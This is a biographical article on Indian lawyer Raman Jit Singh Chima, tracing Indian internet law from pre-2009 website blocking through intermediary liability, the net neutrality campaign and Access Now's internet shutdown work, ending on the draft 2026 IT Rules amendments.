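# Raman Jit Singh Chima: a career in Indian internet law, digital rights and cybersecurity policy

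## Law school and first research on internet control in India, to 2009

Raman Jit Singh Chima is an Indian lawyer who has spent his career on internet policy. As a student, he researched how the Indian state controls the internet. He then worked on policy for Google and helped start India's campaign for net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all lawful traffic alike. According to Access Now's *Raman Jit Singh Chima (Archived Bio)*, he later served as Asia Pacific policy director and global cybersecurity lead at Access Now, an international organisation for digital rights (human rights online, such as free expression and privacy). His career is of interest mainly because it closely follows the growth of Indian internet law. He began writing about website blocking when the government was doing it without a statute, and later worked on several disputes over the statutes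 that followed.

### Free speech and website blocking before Section 69A

Article 19(1)(a) of the Indian constitution guarantees freedom of speech and expression. The state may place reasonable restrictions on that freedom only on the grounds in Article 19(2). The Internet Democracy Project's *Unshackling Expression* lists these as India's sovereignty and integrity, state security, friendly relations with other countries, public order, decency or morality, contempt of court, defamation and incitement to an offence. The restriction must also be based on a law, a requirement that is central to Chima's student work. Officials cannot limit speech on their own authority, even for a purpose that Article 19(2) would allow.

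India's main internet statute, the Information Technology Act (IT Act), received the president's assent on 9 June 2000. Parliament wrote it largely for commerce, with the stated purpose of giving legal recognition to electronic transactions (The Gazette of India, *The Information Technology Act, 2000*, 2000). Section 67 made it a crime to publish obscene material electronically. Section 69 let a government official, the Controller of Certifying Authorities, intercept information passing through a computer. No section dealt with blocking websites.

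Much of Indian internet law works through intermediaries, the companies that carry or host what other people post. The definition that Parliament adopted in 2008 covers anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on another person's behalf, and expressly includes internet providers, web hosts, search engines, online marketplaces and cybercafes. A government that wants a page removed usually orders an intermediary to do it, since the author may be abroad or anonymous. Intermediary liability is the question of whether an intermediary is legally responsible for what its users post.

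In the 1990s the government occasionally blocked sites through its own internet provider. It set up a formal procedure in 2003. A notification of 27 February, G.S.R. 181(E), made CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team, the single authority for blocking. Such teams normally warn the public about viruses and break-ins. The Department of Information Technology's *Blocking Of Websites* (2003), issued on 7 July, set out the details. Only senior officials, police and intelligence agencies, certain public commissions and the courts could ask for a block. A technical expert at CERT-In looked at the site and printed a sample of the offending content. A committee under CERT-In's director then decided on the spot, and if the department's secretary approved, CERT-In told the Department of Telecommunications to have the site blocked. The process had to finish within seven working days,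 or at once in an emergency. CERT-In had to keep complaints and their handling strictly confidential, and nobody had to notify the site's owner or hear a reply at any step.

There were other ways to have sites blocked. The OpenNet Initiative's *India*, a profile by an academic project that tested internet filtering around the world, records that internet providers' licences already obliged them to block sites that the telecom authority identified on national security grounds. Police commissioners could also use emergency powers under the Code of Criminal Procedure. When the Mumbai police ordered a block on hinduunity.org in April 2004, the provider Sify refused, saying that only CERT-In could give such an order.

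The system drew wide public attention in July 2006. Two days after commuter trains were bombed in Mumbai on 11 July, CERT-In ordered seventeen websites blocked, several of them blogs. Some providers cut off whole platforms, including Google's Blogspot, to stop access to a few pages. Bloggers protested, and Chima had this controversy in mind when he began his research the following year.

### The law journal and the Sarai fellowship

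Chima took a combined degree in arts and law at the National Law School of India University in Bangalore. Access Now credits him with co-founding the *Indian Journal of Law and Technology* there and later serving as its elected chief editor. His speaker biography for RightsCon, Access Now's own conference, mentions only the editorship. An early role is plausible, because Chima recalled in 2007 that he had helped to publicise the journal's first issue in early 2006 as a member of the school's Law and Technology Committee. He first met Gulshan Rai, the head of CERT-In, while doing that work.

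In 2007 he held an independent research fellowship from Sarai, a programme of the Centre for the Study of Developing Societies. Chima (2007) described the project to Sarai's mailing list on 28 May and kept a blog about it. He wanted to find out how the Indian state regulates the internet, both through formal rules and through informal measures such as police control of cybercafes, and whether that regulation respects the constitutional protection of speech. His method was to read legal texts and reports and then interview people, though he could do fieldwork only in Bangalore and, for parts of the year, Delhi. He asked the list's readers for small local cases, such as a police notice or a raid on a cybercafe, as well as the well-known nationwide blocks.

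For the project, Chima drew on the political scientist Giampiero Giacomello's idea that democracies tend to begin by controlling the network, because direct control of content meets constitutional objections sooner. Chima thought India fitted this pattern. A state monopoly had provided the first internet access, and when private companies entered the market, the government wrote blocking duties into their licences.

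The police interviews added less than he had hoped. *Internet Regulation in Karnataka* (2007) reports a conversation with a detective inspector of the Karnataka Police, who preferred not to be audio-recorded. The inspector told Chima that a state government order required cybercafes to keep a register of their users, supposedly under the IT Act. Chima maintained that the Act gave no clear authority for this. The inspector knew of CERT-In's blocking role but of no blocking request from Karnataka, and he said that internet providers gave the police users' physical addresses when asked, mostly for particular investigations. This is one officer's account, recorded only in notes, so it is weak evidence about the state as a whole. But it gave Chima a local example of a practice he also saw in Delhi, in which the executive made a rule and cited the IT Act as its source.

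On 31 October 2007, Chima wrote on his blog that he had interviewed some Delhi Police officials and would post his observations. He had not posted them when the blog ended three days later with the Karnataka entry.

### The interview with Gulshan Rai

Chima interviewed Rai about blocking in June 2007. Rai ran CERT-In and, by Chima's account, had also been involved in drafting the IT Act. Chima published his impressions that November in *Sarai I-Fellowship Post 4.1* (2007), with a link to a rough transcript.

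Rai repeatedly insisted that the government did not censor the internet, and he refused to discuss the blocks of July 2006. He said the protest had come from bloggers who had lost access and from the media, which had since changed its mind after cases of defamation and stalking on social networks such as Orkut. Chima noticed that Rai would not say clearly what, apart from defamation, justified state action, especially where political speech was concerned. Rai treated the question of controls at the country's gateway servers as hypothetical, although, according to the OpenNet Initiative, the Department of Telecommunications had announced in January 2007 that it would install filters at India's international gateways. He said he had no information about the monitoring of communications.

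In his answer on legal authority, Rai named Sections 67 and 69 of the IT Act as the basis for CERT-In's blocking role. Chima pointed out that Section 67 deals with obscenity and Section 69 with interception and decryption, and that neither gives a general power to block sites. He took the answer as support for the view that the 2003 notification had no explicit legislative authority.

The government had conceded his point four years earlier. In its order of July 2003, the Department of Information Technology discussed the same two sections, which is probably where Rai's answer came from. It then wrote that there was "no explicit provision in the Information Technology Act, 2000 for blocking of websites". The department relied instead on the "inherent powers" of government. It reasoned that sites promoting such things as hatred, defamation, gambling, terrorism or pornography may have no constitutional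 claim to free speech, so blocking them amounts to a "balanced flow of information" and not to censorship. Rai's department had therefore resisted the word "censor" before he did. The argument is weak because it lets officials decide confidentially which speech the constitution does not protect. Article 19(2) does list defamation and public order, but as grounds for a restriction by law.

Accounts differ on which sections the notification of February 2003 cited. Rai gave Sections 67 and 69. Business Standard reported in July 2006 that the IT Act empowered CERT-In to block sites on five grounds, including public order and the security of the state, but those are the grounds for interception in Section 69. The lawyer Pranesh Prakash (2024), in *Internet blocking and shutdowns in India and international human rights law*, gives Section 88 read with Section 67. The best available evidence is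 the Department of Information Technology's *G.S.R. 410(E)* (2010), which withdrew both of the 2003 instruments in May 2010 under Sections 67 and 88. A department would normally cancel a notification under the powers it had used to make it, so Prakash is probably right, and Rai probably had the July order in mind. Chima's objection holds in either case, because Section 88 concerns an advisory committee and contains no power to block anything.

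### The 2008 paper and the arrival of Section 69A

Chima gave a fuller treatment in *The Regulation of the Internet With Relation to Speech and Expression*, a 66-page paper dated 25 April 2008 that he posted online that August. He argued that states can regulate the internet and that liberal democracies increasingly do, whatever limits their constitutions place on them. In India, he wrote, regulation and surveillance were growing but poorly documented, and there was hardly any informed debate about civil liberties. He concluded that regulation took place "largely by means of executive actions lacking legislative sanction" and was therefore arguably unconstitutional in many parts.

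According to the OpenNet Initiative, many other critics made the same constitutional objection to CERT-In's powers. Chima's contribution was to try to document the practice across the whole system, from CERT-In down to the cybercafe register.

Within eight months Parliament passed the missing statute. The government's December 2006 bill to amend the IT Act contained no blocking power. Section 69A appeared only in the amendments of 16 December 2008. According to Prakash, both houses passed these by voice vote, amid uproar and without discussion. The section lets the central government order any agency or intermediary to block public access to online information, but it must record its reasons in writing. An intermediary that disobeys faces a fine, and its staff face up to seven years in prison. The section and the rules under it took effect on 27 October 2009, according to the Controller of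 Certifying Authorities' *Acts, Rules, Regulations & Notifications*.

Chima's central objection no longer applied to blocking orders under the new section, because a law now authorised them. Section 69A was also narrower than the 2003 procedure, which had accepted complaints about gambling or slander, and for "any other reasons" the complainant specified. The section covers only the sovereignty and integrity of India, its defence, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, and incitement to serious offences connected with these. Under the new rules, an official has to identify whoever hosts the material and give them 48 hours to respond, except in emergencies. CERT-In also lost its formal role. The government later told the Bombay High Court, as recorded in *Big V Telecom Pvt. Ltd. vs Union Of India* (Deshpande, 2019), that CERT-In had no power to order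 blocking and that the power lay with the ministry.

Other parts of the criticism still applied. Parliament let the government, which would issue the blocking orders, set the safeguards. Section 69A allows blocking for the "defence of India", a ground that Article 19(2) does not include. Geetha Hariharan of the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, later wrote two articles on whether the section was constitutional, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2015. In 2024, Prakash found that Indian blocking law and practice still fell short of international human rights standards, including those on transparency and remedies. He also found the earlier problem repeated in rules made in 2021, which let a ministry order blocks on online news publishers although the section of the IT Act behind them does not expressly grant that power.

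Prakash used Chima's paper differently, as a record of what happened before there were any rules. He cited it for two acts by Videsh Sanchar Nigam Limited (VSNL), then India's only internet provider: blocking the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* during the Kargil War of 1999 and, earlier, cutting some subscribers off from the Middle Eastern Socialist Network. When someone challenged the earlier block in the Delhi High Court, VSNL did not deny it and claimed authority under the Telegraph Act. The case seems to have lapsed without a verdict. Sixteen years on, a specialist was still using the student paper as a source for events that had left little trace in the law reports.

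### Freedom House and the Supreme Court clerkship

Chima soon responded to Section 69A as the India analyst for *Freedom on the Net* (2009), a pilot study of internet freedom in fifteen countries during 2007 and 2008. The American organisation Freedom House published it on 1 April 2009. The India chapter acknowledges that Parliament had now given "legislative sanction" to blocking, but adds that the grounds arguably go beyond what Article 19(2) permits. The footnote cites Chima's 2008 paper, and since he was the analyst, the chapter repeats his earlier argument and is not an independent endorsement of it.

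Freedom House scored India at 34 on a scale where 0 is most free and 100 least, and rated it "Partly Free". The score was partly due to low access, as only about 7 per cent of the population was online. The chapter found no sustained state programme of blocking, and attributed the worst episodes of 2003 and 2006 to providers that had blocked more than the government ordered. It also covered intermediary liability. The Delhi Police had prosecuted the chief executive of the auction site Bazee.com over a sexually explicit video clip that a user had offered there, and the 2008 amendments gave intermediaries stronger protection in response. To be protected, a company had to act when state agencies informed it of unlawful material and follow due diligence guidelines that the government had not yet written.

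Chima must have clerked for Justice V.S. Sirpurkar of the Supreme Court as a student, before April 2009. His biographical note in the list of contributors to the same Freedom House report describes the clerkship as finished while he was still completing his degree and editing the law journal. RightsCon also lists training with the National Judicial Academy and the National Human Rights Commission, without dates.

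## Google, the free-speech case and the net neutrality campaign, 2010 to 2016

Chima was Policy Counsel and Government Affairs Manager at Google from 2010 to 2014. RightsCon says the job was in Delhi, and the *Speaker* page of SICW, a cybersecurity conference in Singapore, lists him on Google's Asia Pacific team. SICW and Access Now also say he held senior posts in industry associations, but neither names the associations or gives dates.

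Google's policy staff in India spent part of their time courting politicians. Business Standard described "Internet 1-on-1's" at which staff explained what politicians could gain from reaching the country's internet users, then about 130 million, and suggested ways to use Google's platforms. In September 2012 Narendra Modi, then chief minister of Gujarat, held a Google+ video session that about 82,000 people watched on YouTube.

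Such a team's main legal dispute was over intermediary liability. Google had stated its position years earlier, when Rishi Jaitly (2007), one of its Indian policy analysts, argued that the person who creates content should be responsible for it. He considered it unjust and impractical to blame a company whose systems automatically store or transmit other people's words.

### The 2011 rules and the Dara study

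Section 79 of the IT Act contains the protection intermediaries gained in 2008, and the duty to remove unlawful material is in Section 79(3)(b). The government issued the missing due diligence guidelines on 11 April 2011 as the Information Technology (Intermediaries Guidelines) Rules.

Anyone who objected to a post could now complain to the company that hosted it. The grounds included "blasphemous", "harassing" and "disparaging" content, and the news site Scroll.in pointed out that the Act did not define these terms. The company had 36 hours to act. If it left the post up, it risked standing trial for it, whereas removing a lawful post had almost no consequences for it. The post's author had no way to get it restored. *Round-table on Intermediary Liability on the Internet*, by the Indian legal non-profit SFLC.in, contrasted this with India's copyright law, under which removed material can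 go back up if the complainant does not produce a court order within 21 days.

In *Intermediary Liability in India*, Rishabh Dara tested how companies responded to these incentives by sending flawed takedown notices to seven prominent intermediaries. He varied the notices to find where the process suppressed lawful speech. Six of the seven over-complied. Dara inferred that some companies lacked the legal skill to judge a complaint, and that those with lawyers tended to reserve them for commercially important content. He recommended replacing the company's own legal judgment with an objective test and giving authors notice and a hearing.

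The study's sample of seven companies was small. Without a similar test from before April 2011, it also cannot show how much of the companies' caution came from the new rules. It does show that bad complaints usually worked. The Centre for Internet & Society ran the fellowship behind the study in partnership with Google India, which had an obvious interest in the result. The findings went to the communications minister, Kapil Sibal, and to Gulshan Rai, whom Chima had interviewed as a student. The government maintained that the rules neither violated free expression nor let it regulate content.

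Some websites received many such complaints. Faisal Farooqui, who ran a product review site in Mumbai, told a conference that the site had received 790 takedown notices and 240 legal notices in three years, according to Scroll.in. One construction company demanded 20 billion rupees over five negative reviews by people who had booked its flats.

### Google and Facebook in court

Google was itself a defendant in a criminal defamation case brought by Vishaka Industries, an asbestos manufacturer, over articles that an anti-asbestos campaigner had posted on Google Groups. In 2011 Google India asked the Andhra Pradesh High Court to intervene. The court cited the removal duty in Section 79(3)(b) and held that the company had to face the charge.

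On 5 December 2011 the government went further than the rules required and told Google, Facebook, Yahoo and others to screen Indian users' content before it appeared, as Singh (2012) reported in *The new Internet watchdogs*. That month the journalist Vinay Rai filed a criminal complaint against Google, Facebook and other companies for hosting "objectionable content", according to Index on Censorship's *India's face-off with internet freedom* (2012). On 23 December a Delhi magistrate's court told Google and Facebook to remove material. Vij-Aurora (2012) wrote in *Google, Facebook Refuse to Give In to a Paranoid Government* that the companies' resistance surprised Sibal.

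Prescreening raised a question of legal authority as well as free speech. The Centre for Internet and Society's *Google V/s Kapil Sibal* argued that because Section 79 protected intermediaries, a minister could not impose an editor's duties on them by executive order or "forceful suggestions" unless Parliament first amended the Act. Chima had made much the same objection to website blocking in 2008.

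Industry associations made part of Google's case against the 2011 rules. When officials met companies and other groups to discuss the rules, Yahoo, which was already challenging one of them in court, attended and criticised them. Google and Facebook were known to have major concerns but sent nobody, according to *Stakeholders Steadfast on Changes in IT Rules*, a report in The Hindu. The Asia Internet Coalition, of which Google was a founding member, published *IT Rules vis à vis International Standards* (2014), which concluded that the rules breached both the Indian constitution and international human rights standards. The Internet and Mobile Association of India, which represents internet providers and platforms, petitioned the Supreme Court in 2014 to strike down Section 79(3)(b) and parts of the rules, arguing that they violated equality and free expression.

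None of Chima's biographies connects him with this petition, the Dara study or any of the court cases, although he was a Google lawyer and held senior posts in industry associations.

### Criticism of Google's influence

Google's funding of Indian research drew criticism while Chima worked there. *Beyond the Searchlight* (Dasgupta, 2013), an investigation for the magazine Outlook, listed Google's grants and fellowships at organisations working on laws that affected the company's business. PRS Legislative Research had sent members of parliament a review of the 2011 rules without mentioning that Google had previously funded its work. A research centre at the National Law University in Delhi had signed a funding agreement in 2013 with a clause that Google would "not be excluded from any future business opportunities". The media watch site The Hoot had received $22,000 in 2010 for a forum on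 free speech and another 4.2 million rupees in 2012.

Sevanti Ninan, The Hoot's editor, replied that Google had been "hands-off" about what the forum published, though she agreed that its activities deserved scrutiny. The journalist Shivam Vij thought Indian companies should be ashamed of not paying for such work. Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the technology news site MediaNama, said he did not know Google's motives but supported what it was doing because the state and Indian firms were failing to protect speech online. Google did not respond to Outlook's requests for comment. Dasgupta showed that recipients had sometimes failed to disclose Google's money, which matters when their readers are legislators, but cited no case of Google changing a finding.

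Outlook also criticised a deal in which the telecom company Airtel gave subscribers up to 1 gigabyte of free access to Google's services. Critics considered this a breach of net neutrality because using a rival service would still count against a customer's paid data. The article includes no reply from either company on this point. Two years later, Pahwa and Chima were both campaigning against such deals.

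### Shreya Singhal v. Union of India

In March 2015 the Supreme Court ruled on a group of challenges to Sections 66A, 69A and 79 of the IT Act. Shreya Singhal, then a law student, brought one of them, and the case is named after her. Bar & Bench, a legal news site, reported that Chima had assisted her legal team. His other biographies describe his role in almost the same words, and none includes details of what he did or when.

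Section 66A made it a crime to send online messages that were "grossly offensive" or that caused annoyance or inconvenience, among other things. The court struck the section down. It distinguished between discussion, advocacy and incitement, and held that the state may restrict speech under Article 19(2) only when it reaches incitement, so discussion and advocacy are protected however unpopular the cause. Section 66A ignored this distinction, and the court observed that it could apply to information of scientific or literary value simply because it annoyed somebody.

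The Supreme Court upheld Section 69A and its blocking rules, which let the central government block websites. *Governing Speech on the Internet* (Kumar, 2015) quotes the judges' view that the section was "narrowly drawn", with several safeguards, since the government must first be satisfied that a block is necessary. The petitioners had compared the rules with Sections 95 and 96 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which govern the seizure of publications and let an affected person go to the High Court. The judges held that the lack of these extra safeguards did not make the blocking rules unconstitutional.

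The court kept Section 79 but narrowed its meaning. An intermediary now has to remove material only after a court order or a government notification, either of which must stay within the grounds in Article 19(2). The judges reasoned that companies such as Google and Facebook could not be expected to decide which of millions of requests were legitimate. The ruling gave the companies most of what they had wanted from the dispute over the 2011 rules. It also addressed the weakness Dara had found, because a builder who disliked a review would now have to persuade a judge to order its removal.

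Kumar was less impressed than most commentators. She argued that the court had taken the power to censor from private companies and returned it to the state, without examining the grounds on which the rules allowed blocking or removal. The criticism is stronger for Section 69A than for Section 79, because under Section 69A the government itself decides whether a block is necessary, whereas a court order at least comes from someone independent of the complainant.

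### The SaveTheInternet.in campaign

The net neutrality dispute began in December 2014, when Airtel announced that its data packs would no longer cover calls over apps such as Skype, Viber and Google Hangouts. Customers would pay 4 paise per 10 kilobytes on 3G, or about 4 rupees a megabyte, and more than twice that on 2G. According to Subramanian's *By The People*, a scholarly history of the campaign, Airtel believed that free internet calls were reducing its revenue. Indian Reddit users set up a website, netneutrality.in, to explain the issue, and Airtel withdrew the plan after a public outcry.

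India still had no net neutrality rule. On 27 March 2015 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published a consultation paper on "over-the-top" services, apps that run over a telecom company's network but do not belong to the company. The 118-page paper asked 20 questions and discussed different prices for different services. *For the Net by the Net* (Singh and George, 2015) notes that the consultation paper also discussed a possible licensing system for apps. TRAI reasoned that the apps took revenue from telecom companies without helping to pay for towers and cables, and escaped the regulation that those companies faced.

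Activists, lawyers and journalists formed a loose coalition to respond. They wrote a shorter version of the paper and drafted answers to all 20 questions. Their website, SaveTheInternet.in, had a link that opened an email to TRAI with the answers filled in, which visitors could edit before sending. The organisers hoped for 15,000 responses. On 11 April the comedy group All India Bakchod released a nine-minute video that explained the issue and directed viewers to the site. TRAI received 100,000 emails within two days, and more than a million by the deadline of 24 April, four weeks after it had published the paper. It then published the senders' email addresses, by accident or, as the campaign supporter James believed, in retaliation.

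Few of these people can have read the original document. Singh and George counted 64,775 downloads of it by 5 May, or about one for every fifteen emails, though that was more than twelve times as many as for the next most popular of TRAI's ten latest papers. The emails are good evidence that many people objected to paying extra for particular apps, but much weaker evidence of their views on the licensing questions, because most senders had adopted the campaign's answers.

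Accounts of who led the campaign vary. Subramanian calls it leaderless, while Asia Society's *Nikhil Pahwa (Class of 2019)* credits Pahwa with leading it, and Pahwa (2025) writes in his CV that he ran it. Access Now describes Chima as a co-founder and RightsCon describes him as a "founding volunteer", but neither biography explains what he contributed. The two descriptions may well mean the same thing, since the coalition had no formal membership.

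### Free Basics and the 2016 ban

The campaign soon turned to zero-rating, in which a telecom company doesn't charge for the data that selected services use. In February 2015 Facebook and Reliance Communications had launched Internet.org, later renamed Free Basics, in six Indian states. Reliance customers could use Facebook and some partner sites, including news, job listings and Wikipedia, without paying for data, but paid as usual for the rest of the internet. Airtel followed in April with a similar platform, Airtel Zero.

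Supporters thought some access was better than none. Facebook said 40 per cent of users moved to a full data plan within a month of joining, but outsiders could not verify the figure. Telecom companies argued that varied tariffs would bring more people online, as Inc42's *More Than 500 Startup Founders Come Forward To #SaveTheInternet* reported. Opponents replied that free access to a few established services would steer new users towards them and leave future competitors without an audience. Pahwa had written in 2014 that what Mark Zuckerberg called internet for all was "essentially Facebook for all". More than 500 founders warned in a letter that differential pricing would harm Indian start-ups.

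Singh and George doubted that the campaign represented the people most affected. India had more than 960 million mobile subscribers, but only about 81 million used mobile broadband, and an online campaign could hardly represent people who had never been online. All India Bakchod's video was in English, which narrowed its audience further. The objection is fair, but Facebook could not claim to represent these people either. Singh and George also noted that the Indian debate ignored download limits on "unlimited" fixed-line plans, which Americans treated as a breach of net neutrality.

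TRAI opened a second consultation on 9 December 2015, this time only on differential pricing, and received more than half a million responses. Facebook also campaigned, and in James's hostile account, it and the telecom operators tried to redefine net neutrality as everyone having access to some of the internet. On 8 February 2016 TRAI barred telecom companies from charging different rates for data according to the service, which ended Free Basics in India. The ban covered only pricing, and protection against blocking and slowing of traffic came in July 2018, when the Department of Telecommunications approved TRAI's wider recommendations, with some exceptions.

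Subramanian credits public pressure with reversing a decision that the government had already made through TRAI. The matter was probably less settled than that in March 2015, since TRAI was still asking questions. The campaign also had influential allies, including the Congress politician Rahul Gandhi and the founders of Zomato and Paytm. But TRAI's paper had favoured the telecom companies, and the regulator probably would not have moved so far without the emails. Freedom House also reported that the ban followed "effective digital campaigning".

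Google had interests on both sides. It had backed net neutrality rules in the United States, and Airtel's charges for internet calls would have hurt Hangouts. But it had also accepted an arrangement in which Airtel gave customers free data for Google services. The 2016 ban ruled out that kind of offer as well as Facebook's, so the campaign's main success cannot simply have served Chima's former employer.

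### The Internet Freedom Foundation and the Article 21 Trust

Several of the campaigners later founded a permanent organisation, the Internet Freedom Foundation. Its trust deed dates from 2 May 2016, and it launched publicly that August. Its stated aims include defending free speech and privacy, promoting encryption and open-source software, and providing legal assistance. According to its *SaveTheInternet.in*, the foundation revived the campaign site in March 2019, after internet providers had blocked websites, and added a tool for reporting blocks.

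Chima co-founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, and Pahwa was its first chairman, from 2016 to 2018. Chima probably took over when Pahwa's term ended, and had done so by January 2019, according to a Supreme Court petition in which the foundation named him as its chairperson and described his work there as voluntary. By then his paid job was at Access Now.

Chima was also a petitioner himself, in a case that One Law Street lists as Writ Petition (Civil) 44 of 2019. The petitioners asked the court to declare unconstitutional a December 2018 government notification on surveillance and Section 69 of the IT Act, the interception power that Rai had once cited to Chima as a basis for blocking websites. They argued that Section 69 lacked procedural safeguards and was too broad to meet the constitutional test of proportionality. They also asked how anyone could prove harm from surveillance that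 the state conducts in secret.

Chima also co-founded the Article 21 Trust. It is named after the article of the Indian constitution that protects life and personal liberty and, according to SICW, deals with that right "in the digital age". His biographies don't give the trust's founding date or mention any role for him beyond co-founder.

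## Policy director at Access Now, first worldwide and then for Asia Pacific

Access Now is a non-profit that runs a 24-hour digital security helpline for activists, journalists and rights groups, gives grants to grassroots organisations, intervenes in court cases and organises RightsCon. Chima worked with its policy staff, who analyse proposed laws and try to persuade governments and companies to change them.

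He probably joined Access Now by the middle of 2015. The oldest items in the publication list on his profile there are a June 2015 policy brief for an internet governance meeting in Brazil and a post from that August about a shutdown in Gujarat. This evidence is indirect, since the list gives no start date for his job. It suggests he moved around the time of the SaveTheInternet.in campaign that spring, though it is unclear which came first.

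In early 2016 Chima was Access Now's Policy Director, and he told Bar & Bench that he was "the head of a global public policy team". His later titles were regional. An undated RightsCon biography lists him as Asia Policy Director and Senior International Counsel, and his Access Now profile has the same titles with "Asia Pacific" in place of "Asia". Neither gives a date for the change. He held the Asia Pacific title by February 2025 and still signed with it in May 2026.

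The 2016 interview was about Forbes India's "30 Under 30" list, which included Chima and Shreya Singhal in its law, policy and politics category. Chima said the listing was recognition that lawyers could help shape better laws as well as fight cases in court. He also took it as a sign that internet policy mattered, and hoped more people would work on it.

The regional job covered many subjects. Publications from 2018 and 2019 on Chima's Access Now profile deal with Bangladesh's Digital Security Act and Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme. Others from 2020 and 2021 cover Hong Kong's national security law and the shutdown that followed Myanmar's military coup. Data protection is a recurring subject. Access Now assessed India's draft data protection bill on 15 measures in 2018 and found it adequate on four, and it commented on draft data protection rules in March 2025. It also joined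 a statement in 2025 on Bangladesh's new digital laws and condemned Nepal's crackdown on protesters. These are the organisation's publications, and their listing on the profile does not show that Chima wrote them.

### Internet shutdowns

In August 2015 telecom companies in Gujarat disabled text messaging and disrupted mobile internet service at the request of state agencies. Access Now, then called Access, urged officials to reverse the measures and argued that no authority should ever order a shutdown. The following year about 70 organisations launched the #KeepItOn coalition at RightsCon in San Francisco to campaign against shutdowns. By March 2026 it had grown to more than 366 members in 106 countries, according to the coalition's report on 2025, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026).

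Access Now compiles the coalition's data. Its *KeepItOn data methodology* defines a shutdown as a deliberate disruption that makes the internet or electronic communications unusable for a particular population or place. The disruption must last more than an hour, and researchers must be able to attribute it to a specific cause. Deliberately slowing the internet counts, and so does blocking a platform where people exchange messages, such as WhatsApp or X. Blocking a news site does not count, because the coalition classes it as censorship of one-way communication.

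Each shutdown in the data is roughly one decision by someone in authority. If a government announces a single policy of cutting access during school exams, the whole exam period counts once, but repeated snap decisions during protests count separately. A two-hour cut counts the same as a year-long block. Nepal has only two shutdowns in the 2025 figures, although its government blocked at least 26 social media platforms that year. The block set off mass protests in which more than 75 people died, and the government lifted it within days.

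The figures below are all minimums and come from Access Now's *Worst year for internet shutdowns* (2025) and *One region, half the world's shutdowns* (2026).

| | 2024, as first published | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 296 in 54 countries | 313 in 52 countries |
| Asia Pacific | 202 in 11 countries or territories | 195 in 11 countries |
| Myanmar | 85 | 95 |
| India | 84 | 65 |
| Pakistan | 21 | 20 |

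Asia Pacific's share of the recorded total was therefore about 68 per cent in 2024 and 62 per cent in 2025. Rosson and Anthonio later raised the 2024 total to 304 as new information arrived. That leaves a worldwide increase of nine in 2025, which is uncertain because it is about the size of the revision.

Shutdown totals are also hard to compare between countries. India's are high partly because courts have ordered its authorities to publish shutdown orders, whereas Myanmar's military has probably imposed hundreds of local shutdowns that nobody could verify. India's total fell to 65, its lowest since 2017, and the drop is large enough that it probably reflects a real decline.

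Conflict triggered 125 shutdowns in 2025, more than any other cause. In Tamu, a township in Myanmar, the army cut internet and phone lines that January while it bombed nearby towns. An aid worker there said people watched their phones and went to underground shelters as soon as the signal dropped, because they had learned that an airstrike usually followed.

When Access Now released the 2024 figures in February 2025, Chima said shutdowns provided "a cloak of impunity for human rights abuses" and were "never acceptable", whatever the method. He called on other countries to help end them permanently. The figures for Myanmar support his point about impunity, since at least 17 of the army's shutdowns in 2024 coincided with airstrikes on civilians.

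The absolute rule is harder to defend when applied to everything the coalition counts. The coalition's 2025 data include a 14-hour suspension of TikTok in the United States, under a law that the US Supreme Court had upheld on national security grounds. People could still use the rest of the internet. A full blackout also cuts off emergency calls and warnings, so the case for banning blackouts entirely is much stronger.

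The campaign has had mixed results in the region. In April 2020 the coalition asked India to restore 4G mobile internet in Jammu and Kashmir to help contain Covid-19, but the Supreme Court left the restriction in place the next month. In Bangladesh, where the government had imposed five internet shutdowns during the 2024 student protests, lawmakers proposed a complete ban on shutdowns in 2025.

### The orders to block 8,000 accounts

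The shutdown figures leave out blocks on individual accounts and news sites, which India ordered on a large scale in May 2025. Militants had attacked tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, and on 7 May the Indian army struck nine locations in Pakistan and Pakistan-controlled Kashmir. During the fighting that followed, the government ordered X to block more than 8,000 accounts in India. If X refused, it risked large fines and its local employees risked prison, as VICE's *India orders X to block access to 8000 accounts* reported. Section 69A carries the same kinds of penalty, so the government probably used that power.

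The orders covered international news organisations and, according to DW, prominent Pakistani journalists such as Hamid Mir. Three smaller outlets also lost access to their Indian readers, according to The News Minute's *Maktoob Media, The Kashmiriyat, Free Press Kashmir accounts blocked on X*.

Little is on record about the government's justification. X said that legal restrictions prevented it from publishing the orders, and that in many cases it had received no evidence or reasons for a block. The timing suggests that the government would have relied on national security and public order, both grounds under Section 69A.

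X complied within India but said it disagreed. In a statement quoted by the Daily Tribune (2025), it objected that blocking a whole account censors future posts as well as existing ones. It advised the affected users to go to court, where they would have had to challenge an order that X could not publish. According to TechRadar's *India ordered X to block 8,000 accounts*, X also gave them a list of legal aid organisations.

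On 9 May Indian internet providers also blocked The Wire, an independent news site, citing an order from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which writes most of India's internet rules. *India blocked The Wire amid military conflict with Pakistan* (Yachmeneva, 2025) found the site blocked on at least five networks for a day. India had censored the internet extensively for years, but *Information Controls in India and Pakistan During the May 2025 Conflict*, by OONI, a project that measures censorship, called the scale and speed of these measures unprecedented.

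Access Now responded the same day, arguing that blocking entire websites was disproportionate and that any order should target specific content and meet the tests of necessity and proportionality. It also argued that such blocks make misinformation worse, because they silence the journalists and fact-checkers who could correct it. The statement doesn't quote Chima. The proportionality argument is the stronger of the two. A government at war may have good reason to remove a particular false report quickly, but that doesn't justify blocking everything its author might publish later. The misinformation argument is plausible, but the statement offers no evidence that the blocks had this effect.

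The Committee to Protect Journalists also condemned the block on The Wire in *The Wire's website, 8,000 X accounts blocked in India* (2025). The block ended after a day, but there is no evidence that these protests were the reason.

### The 2026 amendments to the IT Rules

The government has two legal routes for getting posts removed, Section 69A and a notice under Section 79, which also protects intermediaries, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). That protection depends on intermediaries meeting the due diligence duties in the IT Rules of 2021, which replaced the 2011 guidelines.

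The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published draft amendments to these rules on 30 March 2026 in *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders* (2026). A new Rule 3(4) would require intermediaries to follow any written advisory, guideline or similar instruction from MeitY about their duties under the rules. Compliance would become part of due diligence, so a company that ignored an advisory could lose its protection.

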